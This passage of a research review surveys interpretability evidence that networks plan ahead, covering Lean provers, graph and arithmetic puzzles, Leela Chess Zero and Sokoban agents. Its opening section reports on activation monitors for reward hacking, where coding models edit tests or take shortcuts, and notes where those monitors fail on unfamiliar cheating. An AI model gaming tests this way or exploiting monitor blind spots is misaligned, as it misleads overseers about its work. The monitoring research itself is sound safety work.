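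*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a monitor for reward hacking. The researchers found a direction associated with reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple artificial code examples. One ordinary text that strongly activated this direction was a passage about computers designed to do well only on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data.

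Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a remembered solution against instructions, but also reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. A model can do the last two and still solve the task honestly, so the rate depends heavily on how reward hacking is defined. The title's claim that models "know" is also stronger than the example texts support. Those texts suggest that the direction represents the idea of gaming a measure, which could also be active when a model considers cheating and decides against it.

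*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and false alarms on 40,552 test runs by Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4 labelled each suspicious run from the final code, any changes to the tests, and the results on visible and held-out tests. A human reviewer agreed with the labels on 97 per cent of 305 sampled runs. Jiang and colleagues compared honest and cheating runs on the same problem, so difficulty can't explain the monitor's success.

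Their monitor scores the activations at each token and averages the eight highest scores. Combined with other activation scores and simple features of the finished files, it caught 99 per cent of shortcuts with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest runs. The activation score alone had an AUC of 0.987, but the file features alone reached 0.985. Most of this cheating was therefore visible from outside, and the activations mainly helped with cases the file features missed. The activations also allowed detection before the code was complete. The AUC was 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the final turn, although the model may already have written the shortcut by then.

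False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Jiang and colleagues used prompts that encouraged shortcuts because Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in only 0.9 per cent of runs under a neutral prompt. If the monitor's error rates stayed the same at that frequency, 10,000 runs would produce about 89 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

The choice of training labels had a large effect on detection. When Jiang and colleagues trained monitors only on shortcuts that fooled the visible tests, the monitors were poor at detecting attempts in which the model could edit the tests, and most ranked these attempts below honest runs, with AUCs as low as 0.13. Training on all attempts raised the AUC to at least 0.95 for nearly every monitor. Failed attempts to cheat still show the behaviour a developer wants to find, but a monitor trained only on successful ones may treat them as honest.

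Detection was weaker for unfamiliar kinds of cheating. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, AUCs for detecting it fell to between 0.76 and 0.82. In a different programming environment, their main activation monitor scored only 0.63, while another version using the same activations scored 0.92.

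## Formal proofs and constrained puzzles

A proof assistant, software that checks mathematical arguments written in a formal language, covers every case that a theorem describes, whereas unit tests check a program on only a few chosen inputs. A model that writes such proofs therefore can't pass by storing the expected answers. Some puzzles can be checked just as exactly, and before any model attempts them, researchers can work out which intermediate steps a solution needs.

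### What Lean checks

In the proof assistant Lean, a proof starts from a goal, the statement to be proved. Commands called tactics change the goal or split it into smaller ones until none remain. Lean turns the tactics into a complete formal proof, and a trusted program called the kernel checks it, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains. The kernel applies fixed rules to every step, so nobody has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

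*Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) uses the example `a * b * c = b * (a * c)` for real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The tactic `rw [mul_comm a b]` swaps *a* and *b*, which leaves `b * a * c = b * (a * c)`. Then `rw [mul_assoc]` regroups the left side to match the right. Lean also accepts a proof that regroups first, to get `a * (b * c)`, and then swaps *a* and *b* with `mul_left_comm`.

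The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement. *FaithSieve* (2026) cautions that this statement may not match the claim a mathematician intended, and that a failed proof attempt does not show that the claim is false. Researchers who study planning can mostly avoid the mismatch by starting from theorems already stated in Lean.

### Foresight or trial

Suppose a proof begins with a lemma (an auxiliary result) and uses it ten lines later. The prover may have chosen the lemma because the last step would need it, or it may have tried thirty lemmas and kept the one that worked. Lean would accept the same finished proof in both cases. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) points out that Lean also accepts valid tactics that do nothing to finish the proof. A valid early step is therefore not evidence that the prover had a use for it.

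Many provers rely heavily on trial and error. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system in which the model writes useful lemmas before the main proof. For each difficult problem, the system also keeps a pool of lemmas from all its runs and can draw on them in later attempts. A lemma at the top of the final proof may therefore look like foresight but be there because the system kept it through many failed attempts. A study of planning would need to examine individual attempts, including the failed ones.

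Lean can show whether a proof needs a lemma. The researcher deletes the lemma and reruns the rest of the proof. If the proof still works, the lemma was unnecessary.

### Forecasting a proof from its text

No published study appears to read future proof steps from a prover's activations. In the closest work, *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, Kirtania and Iyer (2025) steered three provers with about 7 billion parameters towards informal reasoning. They built the steering vector by comparing activations on Lean prompts with and without explanations in ordinary language. On MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, the best prover's success rate rose from 48.2 to 66.4 per cent. The other two gained 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points.

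Steering made the provers write informal comments along with their tactics, so the comments themselves may have helped. The vector also represents informal reasoning in general, so it can't show whether a prover had selected a particular lemma.

A study of future steps would need to rule out forecasts that use only the text. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) show how good such forecasts can be. They searched for proofs with a prover called Reprover, took the shortest one found for each theorem, and recorded how many steps remained at each point. They then trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter language model to predict that number from the text of the proof so far.

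| Text given to the model | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Current goals | 62.5% | 5.08 steps |
| Current goals and earlier tactics | 75.8% | 3.15 steps |

The test used 8,820 proof states from theorems that were not in the training data. George and colleagues removed most of the short proofs, which raised the average length from 2.5 to 10.1 steps. Otherwise, a model could have scored well by always predicting one or two steps.

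The forecasting model had no access to Reprover's activations, so its success is not evidence that Reprover had a plan. The current goals show how complicated the problem is, and George and colleagues suggest that earlier tactics show the overall strategy. Combining the forecasts with Reprover's probabilities did raise the share of theorems proved from 41.4 to 45.2 per cent.

A probe that predicted the exact number of remaining steps from a prover's activations 70 per cent of the time would not be strong evidence of a plan, because a model given only the goals and earlier tactics already does better. The study should train a text-only model on the same proof states and report how much accuracy the activations add. Even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that the prover has a plan, because it computes its activations from the text, and a better text-only model might do as well.

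### An experiment on planned lemmas

Lean would allow a more direct test. A researcher could collect theorems that have two known proofs, each using a different lemma several steps in. The prover would write each proof in one attempt, without search or informal reasoning, since written reasoning could name the lemma in the text. Before the first tactic, a frozen probe and a model given only the text would each predict which lemma the proof will use.

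The researcher would then replace the activations at the end of the theorem statement with those from a similar theorem that leads the prover to the other lemma. If the prover had already chosen a lemma by that point, it should switch to the other one, and the tactics leading up to it should change too. In the multiplication example, the proof that starts with `mul_comm` should become the one that starts with `mul_assoc` and ends with `mul_left_comm`. That proof is too short for a convincing test, but longer proofs could show the same pattern. Lean would check whether each altered proof works, and a text search would find the lemma.

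### Finding a path through a tree

In some puzzles, the constraints fix the intermediate steps. Consider a tree with these connections:

A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, C→F, C→G, F→H, F→I

A network has to write the path from A to H in a tree, one node at a time. The only correct path is A, C, F, H, so the first step must be C. Looking one step ahead from A doesn't help, because B and C both lead further down the tree. A network that chooses between them at random will be wrong half the time.

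The easiest method is to start at the goal, because each node has only one parent. H leads back to F, F to C, and C to A. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes the general point that a model has to find the path from the goal to the root before it can find the path from the root to the goal. If a network climbs one level per layer, a probe at the last token of the prompt should find the following nodes.

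| Stage | Node added at the last token |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | A, the starting point |
| After layer 1 | H, the goal |
| After layer 2 | F, the parent of H |
| After layer 3 | C, the correct first step |

Finding H after layer 1 is weak evidence of planning because the prompt names H as the goal, and attention can copy it. Finding F is stronger evidence because the prompt includes every node, and the network should single out F only if it has started to solve the puzzle. If the researcher changes the goal to D, the probe should find D and then B.

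In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes each. It wrote the whole path to the goal correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. A linear probe for the goal had an F1 score of 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. From the second layer on, attention heads looked up the parent of the current node and copied it to the last token.

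To test whether the network uses these nodes, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head carries only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before, which is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism.

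The network's six layers allow at most five steps up the tree. For longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes at once and stores the partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It also uses a shortcut that favours child nodes that have children. Replacing the stored partial paths had almost no effect on paths of up to five steps, but a significant effect on longer ones. An early representation of the goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the network can work back from it.

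In the example, the network represents F before it writes C, and F helps determine that C is correct, so a later output shapes an earlier one, as in backward planning. But the network copies the goal to each new position in the path, so it can find F again after writing C. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the representation of F at A causes the network to write F later.

### When two paths are correct

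A tree has only one path from root to goal, so the network never has to choose between correct paths. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch to find a correct path in graphs with two correct paths and one decoy. Short paths had four nodes and long ones had six, including the start and the goal.

They measured what the activations reveal about later steps without training a probe to predict them. A separate network compressed each group of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between pairs of codes:

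I(X; Y) = sum of p(x, y) × log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

This is zero when one code reveals nothing about the other, and larger when knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

For short paths, the activations from the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backwards from the goal. On an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, the same kind of model's activations carried less information about tokens further ahead, falling to about a fifth of the initial value at ten tokens. How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend heavily on the task.

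The team also compared how much the activations revealed about the correct path that the model did not take and about the decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean that they revealed the same amount about each.

| Training | Short paths | Long paths |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Ratio 7.60, accuracy 92% | Ratio 1.45, accuracy 60% |
| Predict several tokens ahead | Ratio 6.29, accuracy 88% | Ratio 1.82, accuracy 85% |

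The high ratios for short paths show that the models keep information about an unused solution, but not necessarily that they consider both paths and choose one. A network that works backwards from the goal would pass through nodes on both correct paths, and might represent the unused path only as a by-product. The ratios also come only from graphs that the models solved. Mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, can't show whether the models use what their activations contain.

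### Arithmetic with known dependencies

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used another early design, in which the researchers know every quantity that a solution needs. In a simple example, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the model has to find Y. The shortest solution computes only X and then Y. A model that worked out whatever it could at each step would often compute E as well.

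The full problems describe things like the number of backpacks in each classroom. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 17 + 13 is 7. Ye and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on these problems from scratch. The models solved 99 per cent of new problems similar to the training data, and their correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. The output alone is therefore evidence that the models can identify which quantities are needed before computing them.

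Before the model wrote the first line of its solution, probes also predicted whether each quantity was necessary. For a model trained on problems with up to 15 operations, the probe was 99.8 per cent accurate on 15-operation problems and 94.7 per cent on 23-operation ones. Probes on a randomly initialised network did much worse, so most of the accuracy must have come from the trained network.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the question with one about another quantity in the same problem, the models sometimes computed quantities they didn't need. In the harder set of problems, the probe had labelled 76 to 83 per cent of these quantities as necessary, although it labelled 90 per cent of all quantities correctly. Many of the unnecessary steps seem to come from an error that exists before the model starts writing.

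However, the probe's design makes the timing uncertain. To test one quantity, Ye and colleagues added its description after the question and read the activation at the end of the description. The network could attend to the whole problem while processing this added text, so it may have computed whether the quantity was necessary only then. This weakens their conclusion that the model has a full list of necessary quantities before it begins answering. Patching activations between two versions of a problem with different questions would be a better test.

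### Countdown and Sudoku

In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target number. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 20, the only useful first step is 3 + 7 = 10, which leaves 10 × 2 = 20. Starting with 2 × 3 = 6 is valid arithmetic but leaves no way to reach 20. A program outside the model can try every combination to check whether each step keeps the target within reach.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that models trained only to predict the next token tended to fail at the last equation. In the example, such a model might start with 2 × 3 = 6 and then write the false equation 6 + 7 = 20. When models were also trained to predict their own next internal state, 54.8 per cent of their final equations were true, compared with 42.3 per cent for the next best method. *LightMTP* (2026) trained models to predict several tokens ahead and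 measured how many solutions remained possible after each equation. This measure is a more sensitive test of lookahead than the final answer, but a model could keep solutions possible by following a good rule of thumb, without representing any later equation.

Sudoku is less suitable for finding a target the model has chosen, because a proper puzzle has only one solution. The model can still choose the order in which it fills the cells.

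Most work on Sudoku has examined how networks represent the current grid. An early example, *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), compared a model's candidate digits for each empty cell with a solver's, and reported an average overlap above 93 per cent on puzzles the model solved. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer network that solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. Their probes identified without error which digits were already present in each row, column and box.

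They then changed the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to write was already present. The network's top choice changed in 99 per cent of 300 cases, so it uses this information. But the experiment tested only the next digit, so it gives no evidence that the network chooses later moves in advance.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a very different result for a network that repeatedly revises a whole grid. Linear probes read information about Sudoku errors and maze routes with about 90 per cent accuracy by the final step, but removing the directions the probes used had no more effect than removing random directions. The network did depend on its internal state as a whole, since removing one of its two main parts throughout a Sudoku run lowered accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

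The mazes also show why the choice of outside check matters. When Rodrigues and Kang removed the same part of the state, the share of correct path cells changed little, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points. One wrong cell makes a path invalid, so a score that counts cells separately can barely change even when many more paths fail.

### From small networks to large language models

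In these puzzles, researchers can check every intermediate step against an exact answer, which they can't do with couplets and most programs. But many of the networks were trained only on the puzzles, and training strongly favors working backwards when a task requires it. As with the artificial sine task described earlier, their success doesn't show that a language model trained mainly on ordinary text also works backwards. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models would solve their task in a similar way. Their input format also made the task easier by using separate tokens for the start and end of each connection.

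Short logic problems help narrow this gap because researchers can give them to existing models. *A Implies B* (2024) studied problems with rules such as "A and B implies C" and "D implies E". If A is true and B is false, a short proof about C should start with B. If the question is about E instead, the proof should start with D. The model has to find the relevant rule and facts before it writes the first word, and the study traced attention heads that carry out these steps. However, the study measured only the next token, so it doesn't test whether the model had selected anything further ahead.

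*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar mechanisms across several models, but it analysed only the problems that each model solved, which were about 75 per cent of the total for Qwen3 and 35 to 40 per cent for Llama 3.1 and Mistral. A stronger test of transfer would give existing models the tree puzzle, include their failures, and check whether replacing the representation of F changes their first step.

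## Chess and Sokoban

A chess player may give up a knight because its capture lets a rook deliver checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that finds it may have represented the rook move first. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, also requires planning ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Networks trained on these games provide unusually detailed evidence that representations of later moves affect the choice of earlier ones.

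### What games let researchers check

A chess or Sokoban position shows everything that matters for the next move, unlike a guessing game in which one player keeps a secret. The rules determine which moves are legal, and a strong chess engine can evaluate any position. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that language offers neither advantage. A researcher can read a future move from a network's activations, let the game continue, and compare the prediction with the move the network makes.

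In chess, the opponent's reply may rule out the predicted move. Researchers reduce this problem by using puzzles in which only one first move wins and a database lists the best play for both sides. Sokoban has no opponent and no randomness, so only the agent's choices determine how the game continues.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. The researchers removed the search and kept the policy network, which takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so attention can move information between any two squares.

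In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, disturbing its activations at h4 should make the knight move less likely.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. They kept about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller version did not, since puzzles the smaller version solved might be solvable by rules of thumb alone. This selection favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The main effects were weaker when the two squares differed, so the figures below describe difficult tactical puzzles rather than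 ordinary play.

For activation patching, the researchers needed a similar position with a different best move. They tried many small changes, such as removing a piece, and chose one that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds:

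log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination, such as h4, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. As a comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that had no special role, and these maximum effects averaged only 0.55.

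In early layers, patching had the largest effect at the square where the two positions differed. The third move's destination became important in the middle layers, and the first move's destination had the largest effect in the late layers.

Attention head L12H12, in layer 12, seems to carry some of this information from h4 to g6. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between those two destinations to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

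Other heads attend along the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues found 29 such heads for rooks, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights, and suspected that they help work out what a piece could do after the third move. To test this, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked the information leaving that move's destination square. In puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

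The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's destination. Leaving out a bias term, it gives each square *y* the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

where *h_1* is the activation at the first move's destination, *h_y* is the activation at *y*, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. But because each puzzle has only one best line, the probe may have found the best available move rather than one that the network had selected. The patching and attention experiments are more informative because they show that activations at this square affect the first move.

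The policy network that Jenner and colleagues studied has no memory of earlier positions. After Black captures the knight, the network computes its next move from the new board alone, so its earlier representation of the rook move can't directly cause that move. The experiments therefore provide evidence for the backward part of planning, but they don't test whether the network stores a move and then carries it out.

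### Longer lines and competing lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to lines of five and seven moves. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's destination had a strong effect when the opponent had captured on the squares of both the first and third moves. It had almost no effect when the fifth move was a capture on the square where the opponent had just moved. Probe accuracy for the seventh move was low, but better than on a network with random weights.

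The head L12H12 is especially important in puzzles that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, seems to carry information back from later moves mainly in longer puzzles without checkmate.

To test whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about 50 per cent. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This helps with the problem of having only one best answer, because the probabilities of the two good moves depended on what would follow each.

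Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation between lines in a newer Leela network. They identified the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, then divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across the two sets. The average overlap was only 7 per cent, so the network seems to compute competing moves largely in parallel.

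Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't show whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. It might have learned a very large number of patterns such as "sacrifice the knight if the capture would let a rook reach h4". The distinction matters for how well the network would handle unfamiliar positions, but less for whether it has a target, because even a network that relies on such patterns would have to represent something about the rook move and use it to choose the knight move.

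### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved, so they left out the case in the earlier four-case table where a network holds a suitable target and still fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined such failures in Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

They adapted the logit lens to read a complete set of move probabilities after each layer. To do this, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the normalisation steps, and passed the activations at all 64 squares to the part of the network that selects a move. They then played the readings from different layers against one another. The reading after layer 10 had a chess rating of 1,082, compared with 2,268 for the full network. Much of the improvement therefore came in the last few layers.

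But in some puzzles, the last layers made the answer worse. The correct move was the most probable one at some earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network could finish the winning line, meaning that it gave more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves when it received the positions that followed.

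In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead of the winning one. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate. Leela has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

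One possible objection is that the middle layers find these moves by luck. These layers often favour captures and checks. More than three-quarters of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, and a similar share give check, so a crude preference for such moves would sometimes rank the right one first for a few layers.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again had an unusually large effect at the third move's destination. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability. The probe found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of cases, removing the single L12H12 weight had a larger effect than removing all the others.

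They also looked at forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9 per cent of these, removing that one weight meant the correct move no longer ranked first. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the group as a whole, although these tests don't show that look-ahead produced the correct move in each of the 8,648 puzzles.

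The last layer seems to do much of the damage. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top after the final attention step and lost its lead only in the final MLP. To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used measures from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety and threats to the opponent. For each measure *c*, they calculated

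preference = sum over legal moves m of p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30 per cent to one that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then 7 − 6 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

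The researchers then steered the network against this preference for safe play. They used ordinary positions to estimate which direction in the activations most increased the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Its success rate on a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. It newly solved 519 of these puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

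This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the failures. But with the same steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so steering must do more than recover solutions the network has already found. It makes the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. The 71.7 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of forgotten puzzles for which the middle layers held a finished solution.

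The network probably rejects the correct move in the forgotten puzzles because caution works well in most games and it applies caution too broadly. It is less likely that training taught it to prefer the wrong move in these positions. Leela's policy network learns to match how often a search program explores each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have strongly favoured that move.

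Lin and colleagues describe a position that fits this account. White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the newer Leela network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. Removing a feature for one of White's own pawns near its king raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that the network had given too much weight to defence. However, this is only one position, and the pawn capture also gave check, so it was not a quiet move.

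A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network lacked the right target. A future move that can be read from the network may also belong to a line it won't play. In a forgotten puzzle, a researcher who read only the middle layers would confidently predict the sacrifice, but the network would play a different move.

### Reading future moves in Sokoban

Sokoban agents can carry a plan from one step to the next. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent with a recurrent network, which keeps some of its activations after each move and uses them to choose the next. The agent learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model for simulating the game. Its network has three layers and runs each three times before every move.

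Each level is an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four goal squares (usually called targets in Sokoban) where the boxes must go. The agent can push boxes but not pull them. Its internal state is also an eight-by-eight grid, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, so a researcher can look for information about a square at the matching position in the network.

Bush and colleagues looked for two pieces of information about each square:

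- **Agent approach direction.** The direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- **Box push direction.** The direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up. The box's first two squares have the label "right", and the third has the label "up". After the box leaves its first square, that square's label changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box off it.

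These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can assign them until the episode is over. This is an advantage over chess puzzles, where the labels come from the best line. If the agent takes a bad route, the labels describe that route rather than the one a solver would recommend, so failed episodes are usable too.

The probes were linear. The simplest had only 160 weights and read the 32 numbers at a single square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Because most squares have the label "never", they scored the probes by an average F1 that counts every label equally.

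Baseline probes of the same kinds, trained on the visible board instead of the activations, did far worse. Adding the eight surrounding squares to a probe's input helped the baseline considerably but hardly helped the probes on activations, so the network seems to store its information about a square at that square. The baseline is fairly weak, however, because a linear probe on at most nine squares can't compute a route across the board, while the network combines information from much further away. The comparison therefore shows only that the agent has computed something useful about its future moves.

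Together, the predicted labels form paths from boxes to goal squares. Bush and colleagues give examples in which these paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from goal squares at the same time. In one example, the decoded path first follows an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one.

To measure such changes, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation while the board stayed the same. The probes' F1 scores rose over these rounds, so the activations became more informative about what the agent would later do. The rise is hard to explain if the probes only detect fixed features of the board.

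### Changing the agent's route

Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a worse route. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

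| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between trials, so the control is essential. The researchers made the levels by hand, rotating and reflecting 25 simple designs of each type. They repeated the "never" intervention at every step, so the experiment can't show whether a single change to a stored plan would last. But in the published examples, the decoded path also changed at squares they had not altered, as one would expect if the agent had formed a new plan around the intervention.

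### Harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same type of agent on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they used it to change a box's direction, they succeeded in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. Many failures were attempts to make the agent push a box where it would get stuck, which the agent tended to avoid. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rate was 82.5 per cent. This score gives the intervention several chances, so it isn't directly comparable with the average.

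The probe for the agent's own movements also predicted well, with an F1 score of 0.72, but interventions based on it succeeded in only 7.1 per cent of cases on average and 20.7 per cent under the generous scoring. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives two likely reasons. First, the agent's path matters mainly when the agent isn't pushing a box, since otherwise the box's path determines where the agent goes. Second, the probes picked up parts of the activations that were correlated with future moves but did not cause them.

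The researchers in the later study needed no probes. They inspected by hand all 96 of the agent's channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers identified 59 of these path channels. Changing the channels for the agent's movements worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent using the probe. Changing the channels for boxes worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, only slightly more often than using the probe.

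To test whether the agent relies on this stored information, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the values the path channels had kept from earlier computation, but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3 per cent when they erased a random 37 of the path channels. The agent therefore depends on carrying a plan forward, which Leela's policy network cannot do.

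The network's weights also show how it builds the plan. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a goal square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route. If two routes leave the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

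Whether this process counts as search depends partly on the definition. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search from both ends at once. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues counted a network as searching only if it generated several plans, evaluated each, and picked the best. They found little evidence of this but said they had low confidence in the negative result. The later discovery of competing routes weakens that result, but the competition is between pieces of a route rather than complete plans with separate scores.

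The 2024 study also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. These cycles usually start within the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan tends to be worse than usual when a cycle begins and to improve faster than usual during the cycle. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. The agent therefore seems to have learned to delay when its plan is incomplete. An observer who checked only its moves would probably have marked the cycles as mistakes.

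### What does not carry over to language models

Both games have a spatial layout that researchers can use to decide where to look. Leela computes a move's probability only from the activations at the piece's starting and destination squares, so Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves at the squares those moves involve. A sentence has no such place for a word the model hasn't written yet. In couplets, the last word of the first line mattered in most models, while the line break mattered in only a few.

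A language model still lacks this advantage when it plays a board game, because it usually receives the board as text. *SokoBench* (2026), for example, represents Sokoban levels with typed symbols and asks for moves as letters, so a model may fail because it misreads the board. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model can identify an object, give its coordinates, predict the result of one move, and track the player over up to 20 moves.

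The format in which a model receives the board can make a large difference to its accuracy. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to play noughts and crosses. The best model's accuracy was 73 per cent when it received the board described in words, but 44 per cent with the same board as a typed grid. Its activations mainly reflected whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, and only weakly reflected strategic situations such as a guaranteed win. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

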